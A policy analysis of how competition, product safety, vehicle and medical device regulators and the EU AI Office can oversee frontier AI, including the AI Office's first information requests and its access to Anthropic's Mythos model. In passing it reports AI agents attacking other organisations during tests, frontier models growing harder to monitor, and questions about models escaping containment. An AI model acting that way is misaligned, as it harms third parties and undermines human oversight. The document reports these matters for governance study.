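In the EU, the UK and the US, the law limits what competition authorities can share with the bodies that oversee or test AI models. The European Commission enforces competition law and also houses the AI Office, but EU competition rules and the Digital Markets Act generally restrict information to the purpose for which the Commission collected it. The AI Office therefore has to make its own requests under the AI Act. British law lets the Competition and Markets Authority share confidential material for limited purposes, chiefly to help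 other bodies carry out duties under listed statutes, but the AI Security Institute has no statutory duties. The US Federal Trade Commission can share what it collects with law enforcement agencies, but the Commerce Department's centre for testing models is not a law enforcement agency.

Limits on which officials can read companies' answers exist for good reason, since companies would otherwise disclose less. But because of these limits, strength in competition law does little for safety oversight unless legislators write an exception. With Android, Google or its approved certifier would hold the most useful safety evidence, the results of certifying rival agents.

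### How competition law can hinder safety cooperation

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits against harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. They usually treat agreements to limit output this way. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a coordinated pause in AI development might also be illegal per se, because rivals would be agreeing not to make or release products.

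He tests this on a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies other developers, who stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and so little legal risk, but a company that stops alone mostly just lets a competitor get ahead. A binding agreement would work better but carry more legal risk, because the commitments and checks that make it effective are also proof that it exists. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor would be easier to defend.

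Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient when the risks are catastrophic, but a company's lawyers have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and triple damages.

There is some evidence that antitrust concerns already deter AI companies from cooperating. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes him in support of a legal exemption that its writers helped to develop. Its writers concede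 that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating. Companies also have a commercial reason to stop distillation, so this example is not purely about safety.

On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. The subscribers argue that this was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that a company may slow down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

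Public support for an idea is fairly weak evidence of an agreement. The plaintiffs may rely more on a remark by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who said the company had already been in contact with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). But companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down.

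Amodei's essay asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies need not wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A bipartisan bill introduced in July, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would go beyond conversations and protect joint work on listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over AI, including coordinated delays. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only for that purpose, and notify the Justice Department before any delay.

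Opponents of an antitrust exemption for AI safety cooperation question whether companies need one and why they want it. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Companies can, for example, ask the Justice Department for its view of a planned collaboration. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that want both safety rules and an antitrust shield, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether safety cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from regulators.

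Guidance would help with information-sharing, which is probably lawful in most cases anyway. But it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who brought the September suit. The agencies issued a reassuring statement on cybersecurity in 2014, but Congress still found it necessary to pass an exemption in 2015. The Justice Department's reviews also often take months, which is slow for a newly discovered vulnerability.

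A coordinated pause is harder to fit within existing law, and the opponents have more reason to be suspicious of it, because a joint delay could protect the leading companies from competition. Felstead's preferred solution is a statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. Complying with it would not be a conspiracy, but he considers such a law the least likely option in the near term.

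## Product safety law and its use for AI

When the European Commission opened Android to rival AI assistants, it left Google to check that they were safe enough. Product safety law has its own methods for deciding whether a product is safe enough, and the EU built most of the AI Act on them. Product safety regulators also know some AI products well, especially driverless cars and medical software. For both reasons, the transfer hypothesis should find more support here than in data protection or competition.

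### How the EU checks a product

Until the mid-1980s, the European Community tried to write technical specifications into its laws, and governments could argue for years about one type of product. In 1985 it adopted a simpler method, revised in 2008, in which legislators say in general terms what a product must achieve and engineers work out the details.

EU law requires, for instance, that toys for small children have no parts they could choke on. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to turn requirements like this into technical standards. The toy standard describes a small cylinder, and any part that fits inside it is too small. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must assume that its toy meets the requirements the standard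 covers, unless they have evidence that it doesn't. A company can ignore the standard, but it has to prove in some other way that its toy is safe.

The company next carries out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the product meets the law. A toy maker that has applied the standards in full can do this itself. Otherwise it must pay a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved, to examine a sample. The company then signs a declaration that the toy complies and adds the CE mark. Most toys go on sale without a public authority checking them, though market surveillance authorities inspect some afterwards.

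This saves governments a lot of work, but it only runs smoothly if the standards are ready.

### What the AI Act copies

The AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk by two routes. The first, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) calls the product safety route, covers AI in products that already need outside checks under EU law, such as the software in a surgical robot. The second is a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring.

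Whichever route applies, the provider has to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, write documentation, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and security. These requirements are about as general as the rule on choking, and harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the detail. The system then has to go through an assessment before the provider signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. The provider can do this assessment itself for most of the listed uses, but biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need a notified body to do it unless the provider has applied harmonised standards in full. AI inside a lift or a medical device goes through that product's usual procedure.

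Market surveillance authorities supervise products after they are sold. In *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the law firm CMS counted bodies that already supervise products as well as financial and data protection regulators, so its total is much higher than the counts of new designations. The list includes Greece's recycling agency. All of these authorities can, under certain conditions, demand a high-risk system's source code. CMS thinks few could understand it, since there may be a huge amount of code and it may change continuously. They would learn even less from a language model's source code, because the weights determine most of what the model does.

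Unlike ordinary product law, the EU AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Engineers can agree on how small a toy part may be, but a standards committee has no comparable way to decide how much unequal treatment by a recruitment tool is too much.

### The separate chapter on models

The AI Act departs further from product safety law in its chapter on general-purpose models, which developers can release without a conformity assessment, a notified body or a CE mark. Their duties depend on what a model can do, estimated by its training compute, and much less on the developer's intentions. Models with systemic risk carry extra duties on evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Commission can also classify a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI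 Act*, expect developers to contest such decisions in court, which would let rich companies delay the stricter rules.

The chapter keeps some features of product law. Developers can gain a presumption of conformity by following harmonised standards, but none exist for models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It instead points developers to a code of practice, which is a recognised way to show compliance but gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, the standard remedies for a faulty product.

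The 2026 amendments borrowed more from product law. If a company builds an application on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office supervises the application with the powers of a market surveillance authority, with exceptions such as law enforcement and finance. This fits the form hypothesis very well, because legislators took many of the enforcement tools from product law even where they had to create something new.

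### Does the method suit general-purpose models?

The main criticism of the product safety method is that it starts from a product's purpose. A company that sells a CV-sorting tool can run it on past applications and see how often it rejects good candidates. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all the model's uses, let alone test them. The 2026 amendments gave the provider's intentions even more weight for high-risk systems. A system now has a "safety function" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. That test is reasonable for a brake controller, but much of the danger from a frontier model comes from uses its developer never intended.

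The method also assumes that a product stays the same. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that changes substantially needs a new conformity assessment, so somebody must decide which changes are substantial. Novelli and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning of a foundation model should not count unless it clearly adds risk, for instance by using very biased data or removing safety layers. This would spare companies a lot of paperwork, but the added risk is not always clear beforehand. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

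Standards are also hard to write for frontier AI, because a committee can only include tests that experts already trust. Toy safety standards use a cylinder to identify parts small enough to choke a child, but there is no equivalent test for a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

Defenders can reply that the Act applies the product rules to systems with a definite use and separate rules to the underlying general-purpose model, which does not need a CE mark. This is roughly what the critics want. Product law also covers how a company works, since many manufacturers must run a quality management system, and that idea does not depend on a product having a fixed purpose. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a part of the code that requires developers to decide who owns each risk, who oversees it, who supports and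 monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it all functions. According to the report, these measures reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries.

To deal with changes to AI products, Novelli and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from medicine, where a company can describe future modifications and the tests it will run, and have the regulator assess this plan before the product goes on sale. They admit that such plans cannot cover spontaneous changes.

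The argument for inspecting company processes seems the strongest of these. Well-run companies probably make fewer dangerous mistakes, and an inspector can check a process without knowing every use of the model. But airlines and drug companies also answer to outside experts who know what makes an aircraft or a dose safe. That kind of knowledge is still limited for frontier models, and a good process does little to make up for the lack of it.

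### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a revised one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, while the rest were still under development.

The rules for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, when companies would have had to comply without any harmonised standard. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. It delayed the rules for the listed uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

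The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the postponement of the high-risk rules mainly to late standards and the late appointment of national authorities. They say that these delays made compliance more burdensome than expected and that keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk rules excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real", because the EU mostly gave itself more time.

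The amendments also remove machinery from most of the Act and require the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. For other products, such as toys and medical devices, the Commission can switch off particular AI Act requirements where the product's own law already gives the same protection. Notified bodies approved under those older laws can also assess high-risk AI for 18 months under certain conditions. In each case the EU responded to trouble with the new law by relying more on the old ones, as path dependence would predict.

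The delay is some evidence against the transfer hypothesis. The EU has used this method for four decades, yet the part of the Act that depended on it missed its date. The chapter on general-purpose models had no such precedent but kept to its timetable, with duties from August 2025 and fines possible a year later. Its code of practice took less than a year to write, although it was about two months late.

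The comparison is a little unfair, because the code gives companies less legal protection and concerns far fewer of them. A harmonised standard also needs agreement among experts from many countries. Still, the experience did not help much, because the old network first had to produce new standards. In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to speed up standard-setting, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The following month the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent. The request may well be right, but it will probably not speed up the work.

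### Driverless cars in the US

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driving licences and number plates, has also regulated driverless cars since a state law of 2012. A company needs a DMV permit to put them into public service. Under rules that the DMV approved in April 2026, a company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 miles without one before it can apply (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). The company must also define the conditions in which its cars are meant to operate.

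On 5 November 2026, three cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, drove into a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt on either day. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard". *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo's cars kept running on ordinary streets. The company also paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

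The DMV had acted even more firmly against Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later and said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide within days, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year.

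The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is a more typical product regulator. Car makers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA deals with defects, mostly through recalls. On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one over how its vehicles handle closed freeway lanes and the other over how they respond to officers directing traffic by hand. They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo had already finished the update on hand signals but did not yet have a fix for the closed lanes.

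Waymo had tried to fix this fault before. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 and filed a recall report in June that described more than a dozen incursions, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The fault came back after Waymo resumed the service. A fix for cars that passed stopped school buses seems to have worked no better. NHTSA opened a query into that fix in November because most of the known violations happened after Waymo had installed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

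These regulators acted quickly, but neither could tell whether a software fix would work until cars used it on the road. The cases also give the transfer hypothesis only partial support. An existing agency acted within a week, but its power to do so came from a law that California had written for driverless cars years before they carried paying passengers.

### AI medical devices

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical devices before sale, and by mid-2025 it had authorised more than 1,200 that use AI. Many of them analyse X-rays and other scans. Most companies only had to show that their device was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Since late 2022 the law has also let the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a device when it approves the device itself, and Novelli and colleagues model their proposal on this provision.

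EU law requires a notified body to check most software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients. In 2023 the EU gave companies until 2027 or 2028 to move their older devices to the current rules, largely because there were too few notified bodies to examine them all. This shortage was a reason to suspect that the AI Act's timetable was optimistic.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency still accepts many devices with a CE mark. In 2024 it started the AI Airlock, a scheme for testing difficult products under supervision, and the first group included software built on language models. The agency examined how well the software performed a particular medical task but did not examine the underlying model.

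Unlike data protection and competition authorities, medical device regulators can demand test results before a product reaches patients. But their authority depends on the product's intended purpose. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice considered a system that recorded human brain activity but was not sold for medical use. The court held that such equipment is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. American law also looks mainly at intended use.

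A chatbot can therefore answer millions of health questions without a medical device regulator examining it. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can use a user's medical records, and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. These regulators can do more about products with a narrower purpose.

### Would the same powers work on a frontier model?

| Case | Information obtained | Speed | Fate of binding measures | Change by the company |
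|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and Cruise | Crash video, incomplete at first | Permits suspended in 22 days | No known appeal | Driverless service stopped nationwide |
| California and Waymo | Incident details; the rest not public | Freeway ban in six days | In force in late November 2026 | Freeway rides paused in every market |
| NHTSA and Waymo | Recall reports | Reports within weeks of incidents | No order; Waymo filed the recalls | Software updates, with some faults recurring |
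| FDA and AI devices | Test results before sale | Usually months | Varies by product | Companies need authorisation to sell |

California could act quickly mainly because driverless cars are illegal there without a permit. The DMV changed Waymo's permit without having to prove in court that the company had broken a safety rule or to calculate a fine, and Waymo then had to show that its cars were fit to return. In the EU, the UK and the US, a developer can release a frontier model without asking anybody's permission, so an authority that wanted to stop it would have to build a case first. Legislators could introduce permits for models, but they would have to say what a developer must prove to get one, and the tests needed to prove it are missing.

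It also helped that the failures were easy to see. Most people can recognize a closed lane, and a passing driver filmed the incident with the highway patrol. If a model helped someone plan an attack, the only record might be a private conversation on the developer's servers, or on the user's own computer if the developer had published the weights.

The DMV could also ban Waymo from freeways and leave the rest of its service running, which made the decision much less drastic. The uses of an AI model are harder to separate. An authority could tell a developer to switch off a feature, such as the ability to control a computer, but it could not easily block help with a pathogen without also blocking help with biology homework.

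Most importantly, road regulators learn from repeated small failures. Waymo's cars had entered closed lanes more than a dozen times before the ban, apparently without hurting anyone, and the company has driven enough miles to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers. Frontier models also often fail in small ways, and a regulator could learn from these failures if developers had to report them. But the worst harms, such as help with a biological weapon, may happen without harmless failures first, so a regulator that waited for a pattern could act too late.

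Some of the advantages carry over. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can update it for everyone at once, much as Waymo can update its fleet. OpenAI and Anthropic are also based in California, so a permit system there would bind them as firmly as it binds Waymo. An authority in Brussels or London would not have that advantage with American developers.

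## The AI Act's first enforcement against model developers

Developers need no permit to release a model in the EU, so the European Commission has to build a case before it can stop them. It has had the legal powers to do so only since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies and was reportedly preparing its first cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic, but it had not announced any fine or order.

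### What the Commission can do

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the AI Office demand documents and information from any developer of a general-purpose model. Each demand must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline. The first ones were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. In EU competition law, a company can leave a simple request unanswered without risking a fine, and the Commission then has to send a binding one. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes much the same process for the AI Act, in which a developer that doesn't answer can be fined only after a second request.

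Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can do so when a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Scientific Panel. The Commission announced the appointment of the panel's 60 outside experts in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The developer must provide access through a programming interface or other technical means, and the AI Office can also ask for source code. The detailed rules on access, experts and fines came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

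Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require risk reduction only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern, so the AI Office cannot order new safeguards after only reviewing documents. Before requiring any of these measures, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points out that this closely resembles the commitments procedure in competition law.

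Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% or €7.5 million for companies that withhold information or access, but that limit comes from Article 99, which covers companies that mislead national authorities. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the higher maximum in Article 101 also applies to incomplete answers and refusals of access.

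Much of this comes from competition procedure, which fits the form hypothesis. But legislators left out temporary orders, the older power that has worked best on AI companies so far, as in the WhatsApp and ChatGPT cases.

The Commission cannot yet use its powers over every model. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This delay matters less for frontier models, because the leading developers have replaced most of their models since then. Developers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it whom the Commission can contact. Such a representative would have helped the authorities that pursued Clearview to deliver their decisions, but not to collect their fines.

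### The code of practice

The AI Act gives little detail on how developers should assess and reduce systemic risks. That detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission approved in 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers that sign this chapter agree to write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each new model, and report serious incidents by set deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. They must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

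Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta signed none of it. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show in some other way that they comply. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told the others to expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information.

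This is a sensible use of a small office's time, as long as signing is a good guide to what a company does. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies the Commission is now investigating, both signed the whole code.

### Asking for Mythos

Before August 2026 the AI Office could only ask for access to a model. In the spring it wanted to examine Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which the company had not released publicly. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told a European Parliament committee on 6 May that talks with Anthropic had not produced access. Around the same time, Anthropic declined to meet members of the Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier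 said the Commission would ensure it got access, if necessary, once its powers began.

OpenAI was much more forthcoming. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led its talks with the Commission, wrote to offer access to a new model for finding software vulnerabilities. *European Commission in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic about access to AI models* (Chiou, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.5-Cyber and quotes Regnier as saying that OpenAI was "proactively offering" it. The offer may well have been sincere, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to make it. It was marketing the model to European governments and businesses, and its main rival was under public pressure for refusing.

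Anthropic had offered ENISA access by June, when Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported on a written answer to the Parliament. In late July the AI Office and its outside evaluators were still having trouble getting access to some frontier models, including Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported on 10 September that the access had come three months late. By then ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Cornelißen reports.

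It is hard to tell whether the new powers led to ENISA's access. Anthropic made its offer before August and ENISA got the model afterwards, so the prospect of compulsion may have helped, or the arrangements may have taken a while. Cornelißen also mentions that the US blocked Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, in June. If that block delayed the EU's access, the power hypothesis would explain part of the wait.

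The episode shows that a developer can choose when to cooperate and with whom. ENISA helps European governments and companies defend their networks and cannot penalise a developer. The AI Office needs access to check whether the developer has assessed and reduced its model's risks. A developer might reasonably be more willing to help ENISA than the AI Office.

Article 92 makes access compulsory, but only for models on the EU market. A developer could avoid the duty by keeping a model out of Europe, but would lose its European customers. For a model like Mythos, which Anthropic at first supplied to a limited group, that loss would have been fairly small.

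### The first requests

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) gives 1 September, but that is the date of a press briefing at which the Commission confirmed the requests. The AI Office therefore took about three weeks to start using the powers.

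The Commission sent the requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Euractiv gives that number for the questions about copyright, which went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. Only developers with the most advanced models also received questions about security, so the number overstates how much the Commission was asking about safety.

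The security questions were closer to frontier risk than anything the data protection or competition authorities had asked. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers protected their models, and the buildings that house them, from theft by people or AI. It also asked how much access developers gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of a model after release. In October she added that the questions covered whether developers ran their models in environments the models could not escape (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

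This case is therefore evidence against the misfit hypothesis. The AI Office borrowed its procedure from competition law but used it to ask about containment and theft. It could do so because legislators had given it duties about systemic risk to enforce, which the older authorities never had.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The August requests went mostly to companies that were not already talking to the AI Office, so it is uncertain whether OpenAI and Anthropic received any. Both were in regular contact with the Commission and had admitted in July that their AI agents had attacked other organisations during tests. On 11 September Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

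Both companies then handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October that Virkkunen had named both companies as recipients and said that several Chinese companies, which she did not identify, had also received requests.

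In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. That last question stands out because it concerned a weakness in the technology, regardless of which company's model had it.

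Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The AI Act exempts research, so the Commission may first have to establish that the Act covers what happened during the tests.

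### Staff

Published figures for the AI Office's staff appear to conflict, mainly because they count different groups of people.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | More than 140 | The whole AI Office |
| June 2026 | More than 40 | Its AI safety unit |
| Late July 2026 | 145 | The whole AI Office |
| Late July 2026 | 38 | Its AI safety unit |
| Late July 2026 | 36 | The unit that evaluates advanced models, by The Next Web's count |
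| Late July 2026 | 34 | Its regulation and compliance unit |
| Late July 2026 | 38 | Extra posts that the Commission proposed |
| 2030 | 160 | The minimum that the think tank Pour Demain recommended for supervising general-purpose models |

The three figures for the safety unit are probably counts of the same team at slightly different times or by slightly different rules. The other 38 refers to additional posts at the AI Office. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported on 31 July that the office was expanding by 38 people, but a day earlier Soares had described these as proposed posts that depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Soares's description is more precise, so it is safer not to count them as staff yet.

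The safety and compliance units together had 72 people in July. Even if all 38 new posts went to them, they would have 110, well short of 160. They are now also responsible for supervising applications such as ChatGPT.

Older Commission teams are larger. The Commission's competition department has roughly 900 people, although they also handle mergers and state subsidies. A closer comparison is the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It had around 130 people at the end of 2024, more than a year after the law's duties began for the largest platforms, and the Commission planned to reach 200 by the end of 2025. Those platforms also pay an annual fee towards the cost of supervising them. AI developers pay no such fee, so the AI Office has to compete for money in the EU's general budget.

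The Commission has been slow to move staff from its established fields to frontier AI. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups wrote to warn that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. But most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, according to Virkkunen's answer to the Parliament, and the office can call on the Scientific Panel. Its greatest shortage is probably of people to run long cases against companies with large legal departments.

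### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, which the Commission already enforces against social media and search engines, gives it a second way to regulate OpenAI. The Commission can designate a platform or search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users there in the six months to September 2025.

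A designated company must meet its new duties within four months. It must assess each year whether its service contributes to systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, harm to minors or damage to elections and public security. It must then reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's maximum for model developers. It can also impose interim measures, which the AI Act's chapter on models does not provide for.

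In January 2026, half a year before it could enforce the AI Act's rules on models, the European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act over the Grok chatbot on X. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office is responsible for enforcing the AI Act's transparency rules and prohibitions for AI systems that are part of services designated under the Digital Services Act.

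The Digital Services Act covers services that the public uses, so the Commission could use it to ask how ChatGPT answers a teenager who mentions self-harm, or how it presents news before an election. It would be much less useful for questions about a model that OpenAI uses only internally, or about the theft of a model's weights. Designation could even hinder enforcement of the AI Act. A recital in the AI Act, which guides interpretation but is not binding, allows a presumption that a model inside a designated service meets the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. OpenAI could cite that recital to argue that the Commission should not ask the same question under both laws.

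### Is the Commission too slow?

In July 2026 researchers and civil society groups wrote to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen, asking them to use the new powers firmly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident. In November another group of organisations, including The Future Society and Pour Demain, asked EU leaders to back every stage of enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU must be able to check, for example, how much computing power a developer used.

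In a public explanation of its powers, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. In support of this approach, it points out that most of the relevant developers had signed the code and had been giving it information for a year. Dialogue also suits an office of this size because engineers can sort out a misunderstanding in an afternoon, while a formal case needs a file that can hold up in court and makes the company more careful about what it writes down.

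There is also a political argument for caution, although the Commission does not make it. After the Commission fined Google in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Holding back for that reason would support the power hypothesis. But the Commission began questioning OpenAI and Anthropic less than three months after the threat, so it has not held back altogether.

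The Commission's own experience counts against relying on dialogue for the hardest cases. Talks in the spring did not get it access to Mythos, and the AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient. Outsiders cannot judge how well the dialogues work, since their contents are confidential. The critics are right to ask for independent checks. The AI Office has had the power to evaluate models since August, and by law it must evaluate a model before ordering the developer to reduce a risk.

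The complaint about speed is weaker. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against X, in December 2023, just under four months after the duties began for the largest platforms. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it will have taken four or five months to do the same under the AI Act. The rest of the process may well be slower. The X case took two years to reach a fine, of €120 million in December 2025, and in two years the OpenAI and Anthropic models at issue would be long out of date.

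### The four tests so far

| Action | Information obtained | Speed | Fate of binding measures | Change by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary talks over Mythos | None for the AI Office by July; ENISA later tested the model | About four months from the May hearing to ENISA's access | None possible before August | Access for ENISA |
| August requests to more than 30 developers | Replies not public | Sent three weeks after the powers began | None imposed | None known |
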